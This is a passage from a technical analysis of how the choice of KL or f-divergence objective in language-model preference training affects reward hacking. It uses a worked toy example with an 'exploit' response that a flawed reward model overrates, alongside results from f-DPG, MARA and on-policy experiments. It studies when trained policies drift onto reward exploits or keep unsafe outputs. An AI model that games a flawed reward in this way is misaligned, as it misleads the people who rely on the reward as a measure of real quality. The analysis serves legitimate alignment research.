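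At β = 1, mode-seeking gives a policy with no exploits and a true reward of 2, above the 1.35 of p*. At β = 0.5, it gives only exploits. Forward KL is infinite for every single-type policy, so it cannot rank them. But if the policy must put 97% of its probability on one type and 1% on each of the others, minimizing forward KL selects the same type as minimizing reverse KL, namely helpful at β = 1 and exploit at β = 0.5.

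Another kind of limit produces the spill that critics worry about. Suppose the network must keep the base model's five-to-one odds of helpful to unsafe answers but can set everything else freely. At β = 1, the target gives these two kinds of answer a combined 68.1%. The best forward-KL fit matches that total, and one sixth of it, 11.3%, is unsafe. The best reverse-KL fit lowers the total to 56.7%, of which 9.5% is unsafe answers' share of all probability, but some of the probability it removes goes to the exploit, which rises from 12.3% to 16.8%. At β = 0.5, forward KL gives 1.5% to unsafe answers and 91% to the exploit, while reverse KL gives them 0.5% and 97%.

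This example partly supports both claims, since the mass-covering fit leaves more harm and the mode-seeking fit leaves more exploits. At β = 1, these differences are small compared with the damage from the limit itself, which raises the unsafe share above the base model's 6% under either divergence.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary language-model training. It argues that having to cover every training text forces a model to "fill in the gaps" with sequences nobody wrote. The loss alone does not require this, since a model that could reproduce its training distribution exactly would leave the gaps empty. They fill because a network cannot raise the probability of one text without also raising that of similar ones, which helps generalization but is harmful when the similar texts are dangerous. The paper also gives the older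 names "zero-avoiding" and "inclusive" for mass-covering and "exclusive" for mode-seeking.

A mass-covering objective can resist reward hacking in the sense that it keeps the policy from abandoning the legitimate modes of p*. It does not keep the exploit out, because forward KL heavily penalizes leaving out an exploit that p* contains. Keeping the legitimate modes helps when p* is mostly sound but training has driven the policy onto the exploit anyway. Under reverse KL, such a policy has a loss of at most 2.09 nats at β = 1, and it almost never samples the helpful answers that would lower that loss. Forward KL penalizes the same policy much more heavily. At β = 0.5 this protection helps little, because a policy that covers all of p* gives the exploit 91% of its probability.

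### How f-DPG turns a divergence into a reward

The charges describe where a fit should end up. How it gets there depends on the gradient, and Go and colleagues worked this out for a whole family of divergences at once. Their method, f-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient), starts from the f-divergence

D_f(π‖p) = E_{y∼p}[ f(π(y)/p(y)) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t·log t gives reverse KL. If the target excludes some responses entirely, the definition adds f′(∞) times the probability that the policy gives them, where f′(∞) is the limiting slope of f.

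Training seems to need samples from p, which nobody can draw directly. The paper's main theorem removes the need:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_{y∼π}[ f′(π(y)/p(y))·∇log π(y) ].

The derivative of p·f(π/p) is f′(π/p)·∇π, and ∇π equals π·∇log π, so the sum over all responses becomes an average over responses sampled from the policy. A standard language model meets the theorem's condition because it gives every response some probability. The result is the ordinary policy gradient of reinforcement learning, with the reward replaced by −f′(π/p), which Go and colleagues call the pseudo-reward. Unlike a normal reward, the pseudo-reward changes as the policy changes.

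| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | ∞ |
| Total variation | +0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | log 2 |

For a response that the target excludes, the pseudo-reward is −f′(∞), which is −∞ under reverse KL and 0 under forward KL. Forward KL still lowers the response's probability. Subtracting a constant from every pseudo-reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the average pseudo-reward under forward KL is exactly 1, so a response that scores 0 is 1 below average. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) lists f′(∞) as 1 for forward KL because it adds t − 1 to f, which changes neither the divergence nor the training. Under any such convention, the push against an excluded response is finite for forward KL and unbounded for reverse KL.

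The reward-tilted target excludes no response, so the infinite case does not arise, but the divergences still differ at ordinary probabilities. The next table gives the pseudo-rewards in the four-response example at β = 1, before the first training step, with the average subtracted.

| Response | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Plain | −0.69 | −0.49 | −0.27 |
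| Unsafe | −0.96 | −2.5 | −0.49 |
| Exploit | 122 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

When the policy equals the base model, the forward-KL pseudo-reward is exponential in r, at exp(r/β)/Z, whereas the reverse-KL pseudo-reward is linear in r. If the policy were four adjustable scores passed through a softmax, the first step would change each score in proportion to the response's probability times its entry in the table. The step towards the exploit would be 22 times as large under forward KL, and the step away from the unsafe response would be 2.6 times as large under reverse KL. These ratios will not hold exactly for a real network, because it shares parameters between responses and common optimizers rescale gradients. By this arithmetic, though, a forward-KL run that stops early has moved further towards the exploit and less far from the unsafe response than a reverse-KL run.

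### The GPT-2 experiments

Go and colleagues tested four versions of f-DPG on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). They tuned the training settings only on the forward-KL version and used them for all four, so any bias in the comparison favors forward KL.

The sentiment task is the closest to preference training. Its reward was r = log φ, where φ is the probability that a sentiment classifier assigns to "positive". With β = 0.1, the target is the base model's probability times φ¹⁰. The reverse-KL policy reached by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest average φ, but it did not reduce the other three divergences and moved far from the base model. The other three policies reduced all four divergences, and the Jensen–Shannon policy did best overall.

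Reverse KL also reduced diversity. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's samples overlap, was 0.70 for the reverse-KL policy and 0.62 for the forward-KL policy. The reverse-KL policy's individual texts were more fluent, with a perplexity of 53 against 59 under a separate language model. One would expect fluent, repetitive and high-scoring output from a policy that has settled on part of its target.

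The paper prints only six sample texts per method, too few to count as data, but they illustrate both sides of the dispute. All six reverse-KL samples have φ = 1.00, and most read like promotional copy or reviews. One of the six forward-KL samples has φ = 0.06. Raised to the tenth power, 0.06 is about a trillionth, so the target gives such a text almost no probability, and its appearance suggests leftover probability. Three of the six Jensen–Shannon samples have a φ of 0.06 or lower.

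A second group of tasks required a particular word, such as "amazing", which the base model used in one text in a thousand, or "Wikileaks", which it used in eight texts per million. In one version, the target gave zero probability to every text without the word. Reverse KL is infinite for this target because a language model cannot give any text a probability of exactly zero, so only the other three divergences could be used. In the other version, texts containing the word earned a reward of 1, and the target was reward-tilted.

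Forward KL did worst on these tasks, even when performance was measured by forward KL. Its policies used the required word in 45% of texts on average, compared with 60% for reverse KL and for total variation and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. The spread between runs was wide (0.20 for reverse KL), so the order of the other three means little. Diversity did not differ noticeably between the four.

Go and colleagues suspect that forward KL does worse because its pseudo-reward, p/π, has high variance. With the exclusion target and the word "amazing", this ratio starts at 1,000 for a text with the word and 0 for any other. A batch of 258 texts, the paper's usual size, has a 77% chance of not containing "amazing", and only about one batch in 480 contains "Wikileaks". The estimated gradient is therefore useless most of the time and occasionally enormous. Larger batches reduced the variance, but forward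 KL still trailed the other divergences.

The differences so far could come from GPT-2's inability to represent the target or from how well training works under each divergence. To separate these explanations, the team took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. Both models have the same architecture, so an exact fit is possible. The reverse-KL policy lost much of its entropy early in training but recovered and converged to the target. The forward-KL policy made slow progress, and its total variation distance from the target even increased.

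This is good evidence, though from only three runs of one small model, that mode-seeking can be temporary when the model can reach the target. It also weakens the claim that a mass-covering loss reliably covers the target in practice. Noisy gradients alone may leave a forward-KL run far from p* when training stops, and whatever the base model did badly would then remain.

On the sentiment task, average φ improved steadily as models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the divergences still ranked in roughly the same order. Go and colleagues expect this pattern to hold for still larger models. That is a long extrapolation, since 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards and the texts were at most 40 tokens long.

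The bigger limitation for reward hacking is how success is measured. The paper's "alignment score" for sentiment is the average φ, which comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so it measures proxy reward. The reverse-KL policy's higher score could reflect better text, a narrow style that the classifier overrates, or both, and the experiment has no separate measure of true reward to distinguish these explanations. On the word tasks, the reward is exactly what the designers wanted, so there was no flawed proxy to exploit. The experiments show that the choice of divergence changes how a small model approaches a target, but they do not test whether any divergence limits exploitation.

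### Jensen–Shannon as a compromise

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + π)/2:

JS(p, π) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(π‖m).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. The version in f-DPG is twice as large, which doesn't change where the minimum lies. Go and colleagues found it on the frontier between alignment score and diversity in every experiment they plotted, with reverse KL at the high-score end and forward KL at the high-diversity end. It also came closer to the target than forward KL when they trained models to write factually consistent summaries and code that compiles. They recommend it as a reasonable default.

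The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward may explain why this divergence trains well. For responses the policy badly neglects, its log(1 + p/π) term grows only logarithmically, which limits the rare, huge values that occur with forward KL. For responses the target almost excludes, the pseudo-reward cannot fall below −log 2, which avoids the extreme penalties of reverse KL. Total variation's pseudo-reward is also bounded, but it jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 however small the error. In a task where the base model started close to the target, this produced noisy gradients and a poor fit.

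A bounded divergence can still produce unbounded training signals. *DyJR* (2026), which uses a Jensen–Shannon-style loss to keep reasoning models diverse, notes that the limit of log 2 applies to the full expectation, not to individual terms or their gradients. In f-DPG, for example, the pseudo-reward goes to infinity, though slowly, as the policy's probability for a response goes to zero.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compromises between score and diversity, but it penalizes both leftover unsafe mass and a missed exploit lightly. Near the target, it is about a quarter of either KL, so multiplying it by four makes the penalties comparable. The penalty for the leftover unsafe mass in the first table is then 0.014 nats, close to forward KL's 0.010 and far below reverse KL's 0.082. The penalty for the missed exploit is 0.18, close to reverse KL's 0.13 and far below forward KL's 1.33. The light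 penalties may help a policy ignore a rare exploit, but they remove most of reverse KL's pressure against a small unsafe tail. Because the divergence has an upper limit, it also does not rule out abandoning the legitimate modes.

### Tests on larger models

Several later studies report a similar ordering, though they apply the divergence in a different place. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) trained models on film reviews and found that reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, which it describes as consistent with f-DPG. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained Llama models on tasks with checkable answers. Models trained with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon remained as likely as before to solve an unfamiliar problem at least once in several attempts. Reverse KL reduced that likelihood more than training with no KL term did.

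The pattern is less consistent for images. In *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026), Jensen–Shannon gave the best average quality scores for two image generators, but reverse KL produced the greatest variation between images on several measures, the opposite of what "mode-seeking" suggests. All three studies vary the penalty for departing from the base model, which also changes the optimum, so they offer at best indirect support for results about fitting a fixed target.

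Kruszewski and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, have since extended f-DPG to a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover, using a proof checker as the reward.

The closest test by a different group is *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which fits the reward-tilted target with several f-divergences on models up to Llama3-8B. *f-PO* swaps the usual names for the two directions of KL, so what it labels reverse KL is the forward KL defined here. It shows that DPO is a special case of this forward KL, consistent with Ji and colleagues' criticism of DPO. Its best results came from α-divergences, a family that runs between the two directions of KL, with a win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers.

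That benchmark is at least separate from the training signal, unlike the f-DPG sentiment score. But the method learns from pairs of answers, and its loss for each pair depends only on how the policy divides probability between the two. The loss does not directly measure the probability of answers outside the dataset, where an unsafe tail or a new exploit might lie. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) adds that the simplified loss for pairs does not in general keep the original optimum. Two divergences in *f-PO* could therefore give different results because their targets differ, a confound that f-DPG's fixed target was meant to avoid.

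## Why a forward-KL penalty towards the base model is a different objective

Some methods that researchers call mass-covering change the target on purpose. They keep ordinary reward maximization but reverse the penalty towards the base model, so that they maximize

J_fwd(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π).

The forward-KL penalty is large when the policy gives too little probability to outputs the base model produces, so people expect it to preserve variety. *Beyond Reverse KL* concludes that the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), typically aligns models better but reduces diversity. Switching to forward KL also changes the optimal policy.

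### The optimum

The policy enters the reversed penalty only through −π_ref(y)·log π(y), so the slope of J_fwd with respect to π(y) is r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y). As in the derivation of p*, the slope at the best policy must have the same value for every response. Calling that value Λ and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Probabilities are positive, so Λ must be greater than the highest reward, and exactly one such value of Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the same slope for several base models and notes that the objective is concave, which makes the solution a maximum.

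Multiplying both sides by Λ − r(y) and summing over responses gives Λ = β + E_π[r]. A response is therefore more probable under the trained policy than under the base model exactly when its reward is above the trained policy's average.

The odds between two responses show how this optimum treats low scores:

π(unsafe)/π(plain) = [π_ref(unsafe)/π_ref(plain)]·(Λ − r(plain))/(Λ − r(unsafe)).

The reward-tilted distribution reduces a low-scoring response's probability exponentially in the reward difference, whereas the forward-KL penalty reduces it only in inverse proportion to how far the response's reward is below Λ.

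The same objective appears in game-playing programs. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) showed that the moves AlphaZero visits during its search approximately follow the solution of a regularized objective. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes that objective as expected value minus a multiple of KL(π_0‖π), where π_0 is the program's prior policy over moves. At the optimum, the moves have equal upper-confidence scores, where each score is a move's estimated value plus an exploration bonus. In the slope above, the bonus is β·π_ref/π, which is large for responses that are much less likely under π than under π_ref. Exploration is useful in a game search because further visits can correct a bad value estimate, but drawing more samples does not correct a reward model.

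### Four responses at the same proxy reward

In the earlier four-response example, the target with β = 1 has a mean proxy reward of 2.09. The reversed penalty reaches the same mean at β ≈ 3.92, with Λ ≈ 6.015.

| Response | Proxy reward | Base model | Reward-tilted target, β = 1 | Forward-KL penalty, β ≈ 3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 30% | 68% | 29% |
| Plain | 0 | 63.9% | 20% | 42% |
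| Unsafe | −2 | 6% | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| Exploit | 6 | 0.1% | 12% | 26% |
| Mean true reward | | 0.48 | 1.35 | 0.53 |

The forward-KL penalty gives the exploit twice the probability it has under p* and the unsafe response twelve times its probability under p*. The helpful answer's reward of 2 is slightly below the policy's average, so that answer loses a little probability. Almost all of the gain in proxy reward comes from the exploit. Even at the best β, near 5.5, true reward under this penalty is only about 0.69, half of what the tilted target reaches.

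The unsafe response persists under the forward-KL penalty because its odds against the plain one are multiplied by 6.015/8.015, a fall of only a quarter. Under the tilt, they fall by 86%. A smaller β barely changes the forward-KL factor, which can't drop below 0.75 because Λ can't drop below 6. To match the tilt's suppression at this Λ, the unsafe response would need a reward of about −38 instead of −2. At β = 0.5, the exploit has a probability of 91% under both objectives, but the unsafe response has 0.37% under the forward-KL penalty and 0.0006% under the tilt.

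These numbers come from one invented example, and another reward model or base model would change their sizes. But whenever rewards take at least three values, the forward-KL optimum gives more probability than p* to both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring responses at equal mean proxy reward. The ratio of the forward-KL optimum to p* is a constant times exp(−r/b)/(Λ − r), where b is the tilt's temperature. The logarithm of this ratio is convex in r, so the forward-KL optimum can give more probability only at the two ends of the reward range and less in the middle. Both distributions sum to 1 and have the same mean reward, so both ends must gain. Whether the highest-scoring responses are exploits depends on the reward model, and an exploit with a middling score could receive less probability than it does under p*.

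Under a forward-KL penalty, an exploit's rarity in the base model offers little protection. The penalty weights each response by π_ref(y), so a response that the base model almost never gives contributes almost nothing, however common it becomes in the trained model. The penalty for promoting it comes from the probability taken from other responses. If training shifts 26% of the probability to an exploit and the other responses keep their relative odds, the forward-KL penalty is about 0.30 nats. The usual reverse-KL penalty for the same shift is 1.2 nats if the base model gives the exploit once in a thousand draws, and 4.8 nats if it gives it once in a billion.

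In the example, an exploit with a base probability of one in a billion would still get about 26% at β = 3.92, whereas the tilted target at β = 1 would give it about one chance in seven million. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which the highest rewards lie outside the base model's support (the responses it gives nonzero probability). The forward-KL optimum can then place probability outside the support, with no preference among the top-scoring responses. If some response within the support ties for the highest reward, responses outside it get no probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, but the example comes close to the limit for any β below about 5.3. A training run would still have to sample such an exploit before it could reinforce it, so a short run may end far from the optimum.

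### Two penalties, one tendency to collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues give this optimum in the same paper (ICLR 2026) and also prove that maximizing J_fwd is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. The slope of a forward KL to a target h is −h(y)/π(y). The slope of J_fwd includes the reward without dividing it by π(y), so the two can match only if h changes with the policy or the reward is constant. The penalty alone is a forward-KL fit to the base model. J_fwd therefore combines reward maximization with imitation of the base model, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn that its target may not be mass-covering.

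A method's name may not make this distinction clear. Some work suggests that GRPO implementations may have accidentally estimated the forward-KL penalty instead of the usual reverse-KL penalty.

Either penalty can produce an optimum with several modes if β is suitable. In a toy problem with 100 possible tokens, the base model favoured an answer with reward 0.75 over a rarer one with reward 1. Under the usual reverse-KL penalty, the optimum switches to favouring the rarer answer when β falls below about 0.132, and the experiment showed the switch between 0.15 and 0.10. When two answers have equal rewards, both penalties keep the base model's odds between them, so switching to forward KL does not help with harm that the reward model misses.

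To see whether collapse occurs in practice, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. Most chose 1, which the base model preferred. In theory, the exact optimum keeps the base model's odds, which explains why training did not even out the two answers but not why one disappeared. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to attribute to the objective. Sampling noise and the course of training probably contributed.

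### MARA, and what it might do to exploits

If the target causes the collapse, a better target should prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward of every response that scores at least a threshold τ. It picks an anchor z, the response above the threshold that the base model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of each other response above the threshold with

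r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

MARA gives high-scoring responses larger bonuses the rarer they are under the base model. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, the bonus exactly cancels the rarity, so every response above τ has the same probability in the new target. Responses below τ keep their original rewards. The proof covers only the reverse-KL penalty, although the team also tried MARA with forward KL.

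On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often, and MARA matched ordinary training on correctness under both penalties. A second experiment is more relevant to reward hacking because it used a learned reward model. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real chat prompts, then used a different, larger reward model to score its answers to a separate set of prompts.

| Method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers in 10 |
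|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 |

RLOO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm on which the team built MARA, earned the highest training reward but a lower separate score than either MARA run. This pattern would be expected if MARA overfits its reward model less, but the evidence is weak. The gap between RLOO and the forward-KL version of MARA is about two standard errors, and the gap between RLOO and the other MARA run is little more than one. The two columns of scores also use different prompts, and both reward models come from the Skywork family, so they may share errors. The table has no ordinary forward-KL run, so the gain from reversing the penalty cannot be separated from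 the gain from MARA.

The third experiment searched for drug-like molecules, using a reward that combined several properties, including a simulated and admittedly crude estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established algorithm. When the cut-off was raised to 0.85 and every synthesis step had to be of one common type, MARA found 1,235 and REINVENT found 1,098. At another setting of the algorithms' main coefficient, REINVENT found more on this stricter task, 1,488 to 1,404. These counts all use the training reward, so they don't measure whether the extra molecules would bind any better.

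None of the three experiments tests MARA on a reward with a known flaw, so we can only infer from its formula how it would affect exploits. MARA gives a bonus to high-scoring responses that the base model rarely produces, and an exploit fits that description.

Setting τ = 2 in the four-response example puts the helpful answer and the exploit above the threshold, with the helpful answer as anchor. At β = 1, MARA raises the exploit's reward from 6 to 7.7 and its share of the target from 12% to 44%. At β = 0.5, it lowers the exploit's reward to 4.85 and its share from 91% to 49%. MARA removes the protection against the exploit that its rarity provided, but it also does not count how far a score exceeds the threshold, so the exploit loses the advantage of its inflated score. Which effect is larger depends on β, and in this example they cancel at β ≈ 0.70.

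The exploits' share of MARA's target also depends on how many there are, because MARA equalizes individual responses rather than kinds of response. If the exploit has nine equally likely wordings and the helpful answer has one, the exploits take up 87% of the MARA target at β = 1, while their combined share of the ordinary target stays at 12%. Harmful responses that the reward model overrates would also get a larger share under MARA. If the reward model scored the unsafe response at 2, that response would make up 12% of the ordinary target and 30% of MARA's.

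The practical version of MARA limits this problem somewhat. It chooses the anchor from the current batch of samples and changes rewards only within that batch, so it cannot promote an exploit that has not been sampled. It could still strongly reinforce a rare exploit once one appears. With a reliable correctness check, the same bonus would go to rare correct answers, which is the method's purpose.

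### Forward KL on verified answers

*The Choice of Divergence*, also published at ICLR 2026, makes a more favourable case for mass-covering penalties, but its method differs from J_fwd. Before training, the team samples eight answers to each prompt. If a Llama model gets at least six right, the prompt counts as nearly mastered. The team then draws one more answer to each nearly mastered prompt and keeps the prompt in that group only if the answer is correct. Training raises the probability of these extra answers. On all other prompts, it maximizes reward with no KL term.

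On the mastered prompts, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers, and the paper describes the forward-KL version as a kind of experience replay. The loss pulls the policy towards only the correct part of the base model's distribution. No prompt has both a reward term and a forward-KL penalty, so the optimum derived above applies to neither group of prompts.

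The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. Spider is a second database query benchmark, and the last column averages six mathematics benchmarks that the model was not trained on. The figures for several attempts are the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one attempt.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8–64 attempts |
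|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL term | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On BIRD itself, the forward-KL and reverse-KL versions perform about equally well. The forward-KL version does better on the other tasks, most clearly in mathematics, where its average matches the base model's, although it scores below the base model on three of the six benchmarks. Another test started from a model that wrote queries in five styles. After training with the reverse-KL penalty, the model used mostly one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix.

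These benefits are real, but the comparison does not isolate the direction of the divergence, because the reverse-KL penalty covered every prompt and all of the policy's answers, right or wrong, while the forward-KL penalty covered only mastered prompts and correct answers. An ablation with the Jensen–Shannon version shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Applying the divergence to the entire training set rather than selectively raised success within 16 attempts on BIRD from 72.4% to 76.6%, above the base model, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, below plain GRPO.

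The experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking. A program checks the answers during both training and testing, which leaves far less room for exploits than a learned reward model does, and the team did not look for any. If the checker were faulty, the policy would be most likely to exploit it on prompts outside the mastered group, where only what the policy retains from the replayed answers keeps it near the base model.

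They also don't show that a mass-covering penalty is safe when the tail contains harmful responses. The team wants to preserve "the diversity of correct solutions, not the noise of incorrect ones", and it discards the incorrect ones before applying the loss. A safety version would need a similar filter for harmful responses, and the model would learn to imitate any that the filter missed. Without a filter, the penalty would preserve a rare harmful response the same way it preserves a rare correct proof, and an attacker who samples 16 responses also needs only one success.

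## How the source of training samples decides what the fit can see

The source of the training responses can matter as much as the choice between forward and reverse KL. On-policy training uses fresh responses from the current policy, while off-policy training uses responses from elsewhere, such as the base model or a fixed dataset.

A forward-KL fit can use a fixed dataset or reweighted samples from the base model, whereas a reverse-KL fit needs the policy's own responses. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) consider training on expert demonstrations, where minimizing forward KL is the same as supervised fine-tuning. Their reverse-KL fit also needs a second network that learns to tell the policy's samples from the demonstrations, because the expert's probability of giving a new response is unknown.

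### How often an exploit appears

The exploit in the four-response example has a base probability of 0.001. A group of 8 draws from the base model contains it 0.8% of the time, a group of 64 about 6% of the time, and a group of 512 about 40% of the time. Most small groups therefore contain no example of the reward model's error.

When the exploit does appear in a group, it gets most of the training weight. Suppose a group contains the exploit, two helpful responses and five plain ones, and training weights each response by exp(r/β) with β = 1. The exploit has a weight of e⁶, or about 403, while the two helpful responses total 14.8 and the five plain ones total 5. Once the weights are normalized, the exploit has 95% of the total.

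This division happens separately in each group, so the target distribution depends on the group size. A policy that minimizes the average loss gives each response its average weight over all possible groups. The table shows this average weight for the exploit.

| Draws per group | Groups containing the exploit | Average weight, β = 1 | Average weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
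| 64 | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 512 | 40% | 10% | 38% |
| Unlimited (p*) | 100% | 12% | 91% |

At β = 0.5, a perfectly trained policy would produce exploits 0.8% of the time, although its nominal target produces them 91% of the time. Training on more groups of 8 samples doesn't close this gap, because an exploit can get at most 100% of the weight in the few groups that contain it. The low rate would look like strong resistance to reward hacking, but it would come from the sampling, not from the direction of the KL divergence.

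Small groups also preserve more of the unsafe tail. With 8 draws and β = 1, the unsafe response has an average weight of 0.39%, compared with 0.25% under p*. In a group of one, the only response gets all the weight whatever its reward, so training copies the base model, including its 6% rate of unsafe responses.

### Weighted likelihood

The weights come from rewriting the forward KL. Since p* is fixed, minimizing KL(p*‖π) is the same as maximizing the average of log π(y) over responses from p*. Nobody can sample from p* directly, so the samples come from some other distribution v, and a ratio corrects for the difference:

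E_{p*}[log π(y)] = E_v[ (p*(y)/v(y))·log π(y) ].

Substituting the formula for p* turns the ratio into exp(r(y)/β)·π_ref(y)/v(y), divided by Z. Since Z is unknown, the method computes the rest of the ratio for each of N samples and divides by the sum:

s_i = exp(r(y_i)/β)·π_ref(y_i)/v(y_i), w_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j, loss = −Σ_i w_i·log π(y_i).

If v is the base model, the factor π_ref/v is 1 and the weights are a softmax over r/β, as in the group above. Zhu and colleagues instead use a copy of the policy as v and refresh it from time to time. The factor π_ref/v then corrects for the change in samples. If v gives a response ten times its base probability, each sample of that response counts a tenth as much, so the target stays at p*. Old samples also remain valid, so training can reuse them.

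Every w_i is positive, so the loss pushes up the log-probability of every sampled response, including unsafe ones. An unsafe response can lose probability only if the loss pushes other responses up more, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

For the earlier policy, which passes four adjustable scores through a softmax, one step now changes each score in proportion to the response's total weight in the group minus its current probability. In a group with one unsafe, two helpful and five plain responses at β = 1, the unsafe response has a weight of 0.007 and a current probability of 0.06, so its score changes by −0.053. Sampling the unsafe response slows its decline, since its score would have changed by −0.060 if the group had contained no unsafe response.

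A real model can produce a huge number of unsafe wordings. If 10,000 equally likely wordings share the 6%, the sampled one has a weight of 0.007 and a probability of 0.000006, so its score goes up. The others go down a little through normalization, unless the network treats them as similar to the sampled one and raises them too. Over many groups, the low weight should still reduce the total probability of unsafe wordings, but a short run on small groups may end before that happens.

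Other losses compare responses and directly lower the probability of the worse ones. Subtracting the average weight, 1/8, from each weight in the group changes the unsafe response's coefficient from 0.007 to −0.118. Reward-maximizing methods such as GRPO similarly subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair while lowering that of the other.

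When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on Sudoku puzzles with small groups of sampled responses, it did not improve at all without this correction. They explain that a small group can miss good responses, and training then promotes whatever the group does contain, good or bad, at the expense of everything else. Three ways of subtracting a baseline from the weights all fixed the problem.

With samples from the current policy, subtracting a constant only reduces noise, as it does in f-DPG. One of the three baselines instead subtracts weights computed with the rewards reversed, which correspond to a target that favors bad responses. In the four-response example at β = 1, that target gives the unsafe response a probability of 39%. The resulting objective is no longer a forward KL to p*, because the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability for bad responses goes to zero. This would help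 with an unsafe tail, at least where the reward model gives harmful responses low rewards, but the safety would then come from the subtraction rather than from covering the target.

### What on-policy sampling amplifies and suppresses

When samples always come from the base model, the exploit appears in 0.8% of groups of 8 throughout training. Under on-policy training, samples come from the model being trained, so the exploit appears more often as updates reinforce it. The first time it appears beside two helpful and five plain responses, its reward is 4.75 above the group's average, and the update makes it more likely. Once its probability reaches 1%, it appears in 8% of groups, and at 10% it appears in 57%. A reward model's error can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly.

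The KL penalty in J eventually stops this growth. At β = 1, the growth stops once the exploit reaches its 12% share of p*. On-policy sampling finds the exploit sooner but does not change how much of it remains after a complete fit.

The π_ref/v factor serves the same purpose in weighted-likelihood training. If a method samples from its own policy and weights by exp(r/β) without that factor, each round reweights the already reweighted policy from the previous round. After two perfect rounds at β = 1, the policy matches the target for β = 0.5, and exploits have risen from 12% to 91%. A likelihood loss that looks mass-covering can therefore favor high-reward samples far more strongly than its stated β implies.

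The same feedback also suppresses bad responses that the policy still produces. At 6%, the unsafe response appears in 39% of groups of 8, and each time its low reward makes it less likely. A fixed dataset can't provide this correction if it lacks the bad responses that this policy gives. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about preference methods that use fresh samples, which reveal ranking errors that fixed comparisons can hide, but it adds that these methods are still limited by what the model produces. On-policy training is therefore better at removing common failures than rare ones. Once the unsafe response is down to 0.1%, it appears in only 0.8% of groups, so there is almost no pressure to reduce it further.

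### Experiments with on-policy data

The best-known evidence on sampling comes from *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by Tajwar and colleagues. The paper classifies training methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they use a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of some responses. PPO does both, DPO in its usual form does only the second, and supervised training on preferred answers does neither.

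The experiments varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many responses were collected before each refresh of the policy that generated them. In the most informative tasks, the true reward was a known function of response length, but training used a reward model learned from preferences. When the best responses were very short, and therefore rare under the base model, PPO did better with fresher samples. The advantage grew when the preference data looked unlike the base model's output. Freshness made little difference when the best length was typical of the base model. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on simulated human preferences also did better with fresher samples.

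Negative gradients also helped when good responses were rare. DPO clearly beat supervised training on preferred answers in that case, but the two performed alike when good responses were common. Using DPO's loss on fresh samples worked best on the length tasks where optimal responses were rare.

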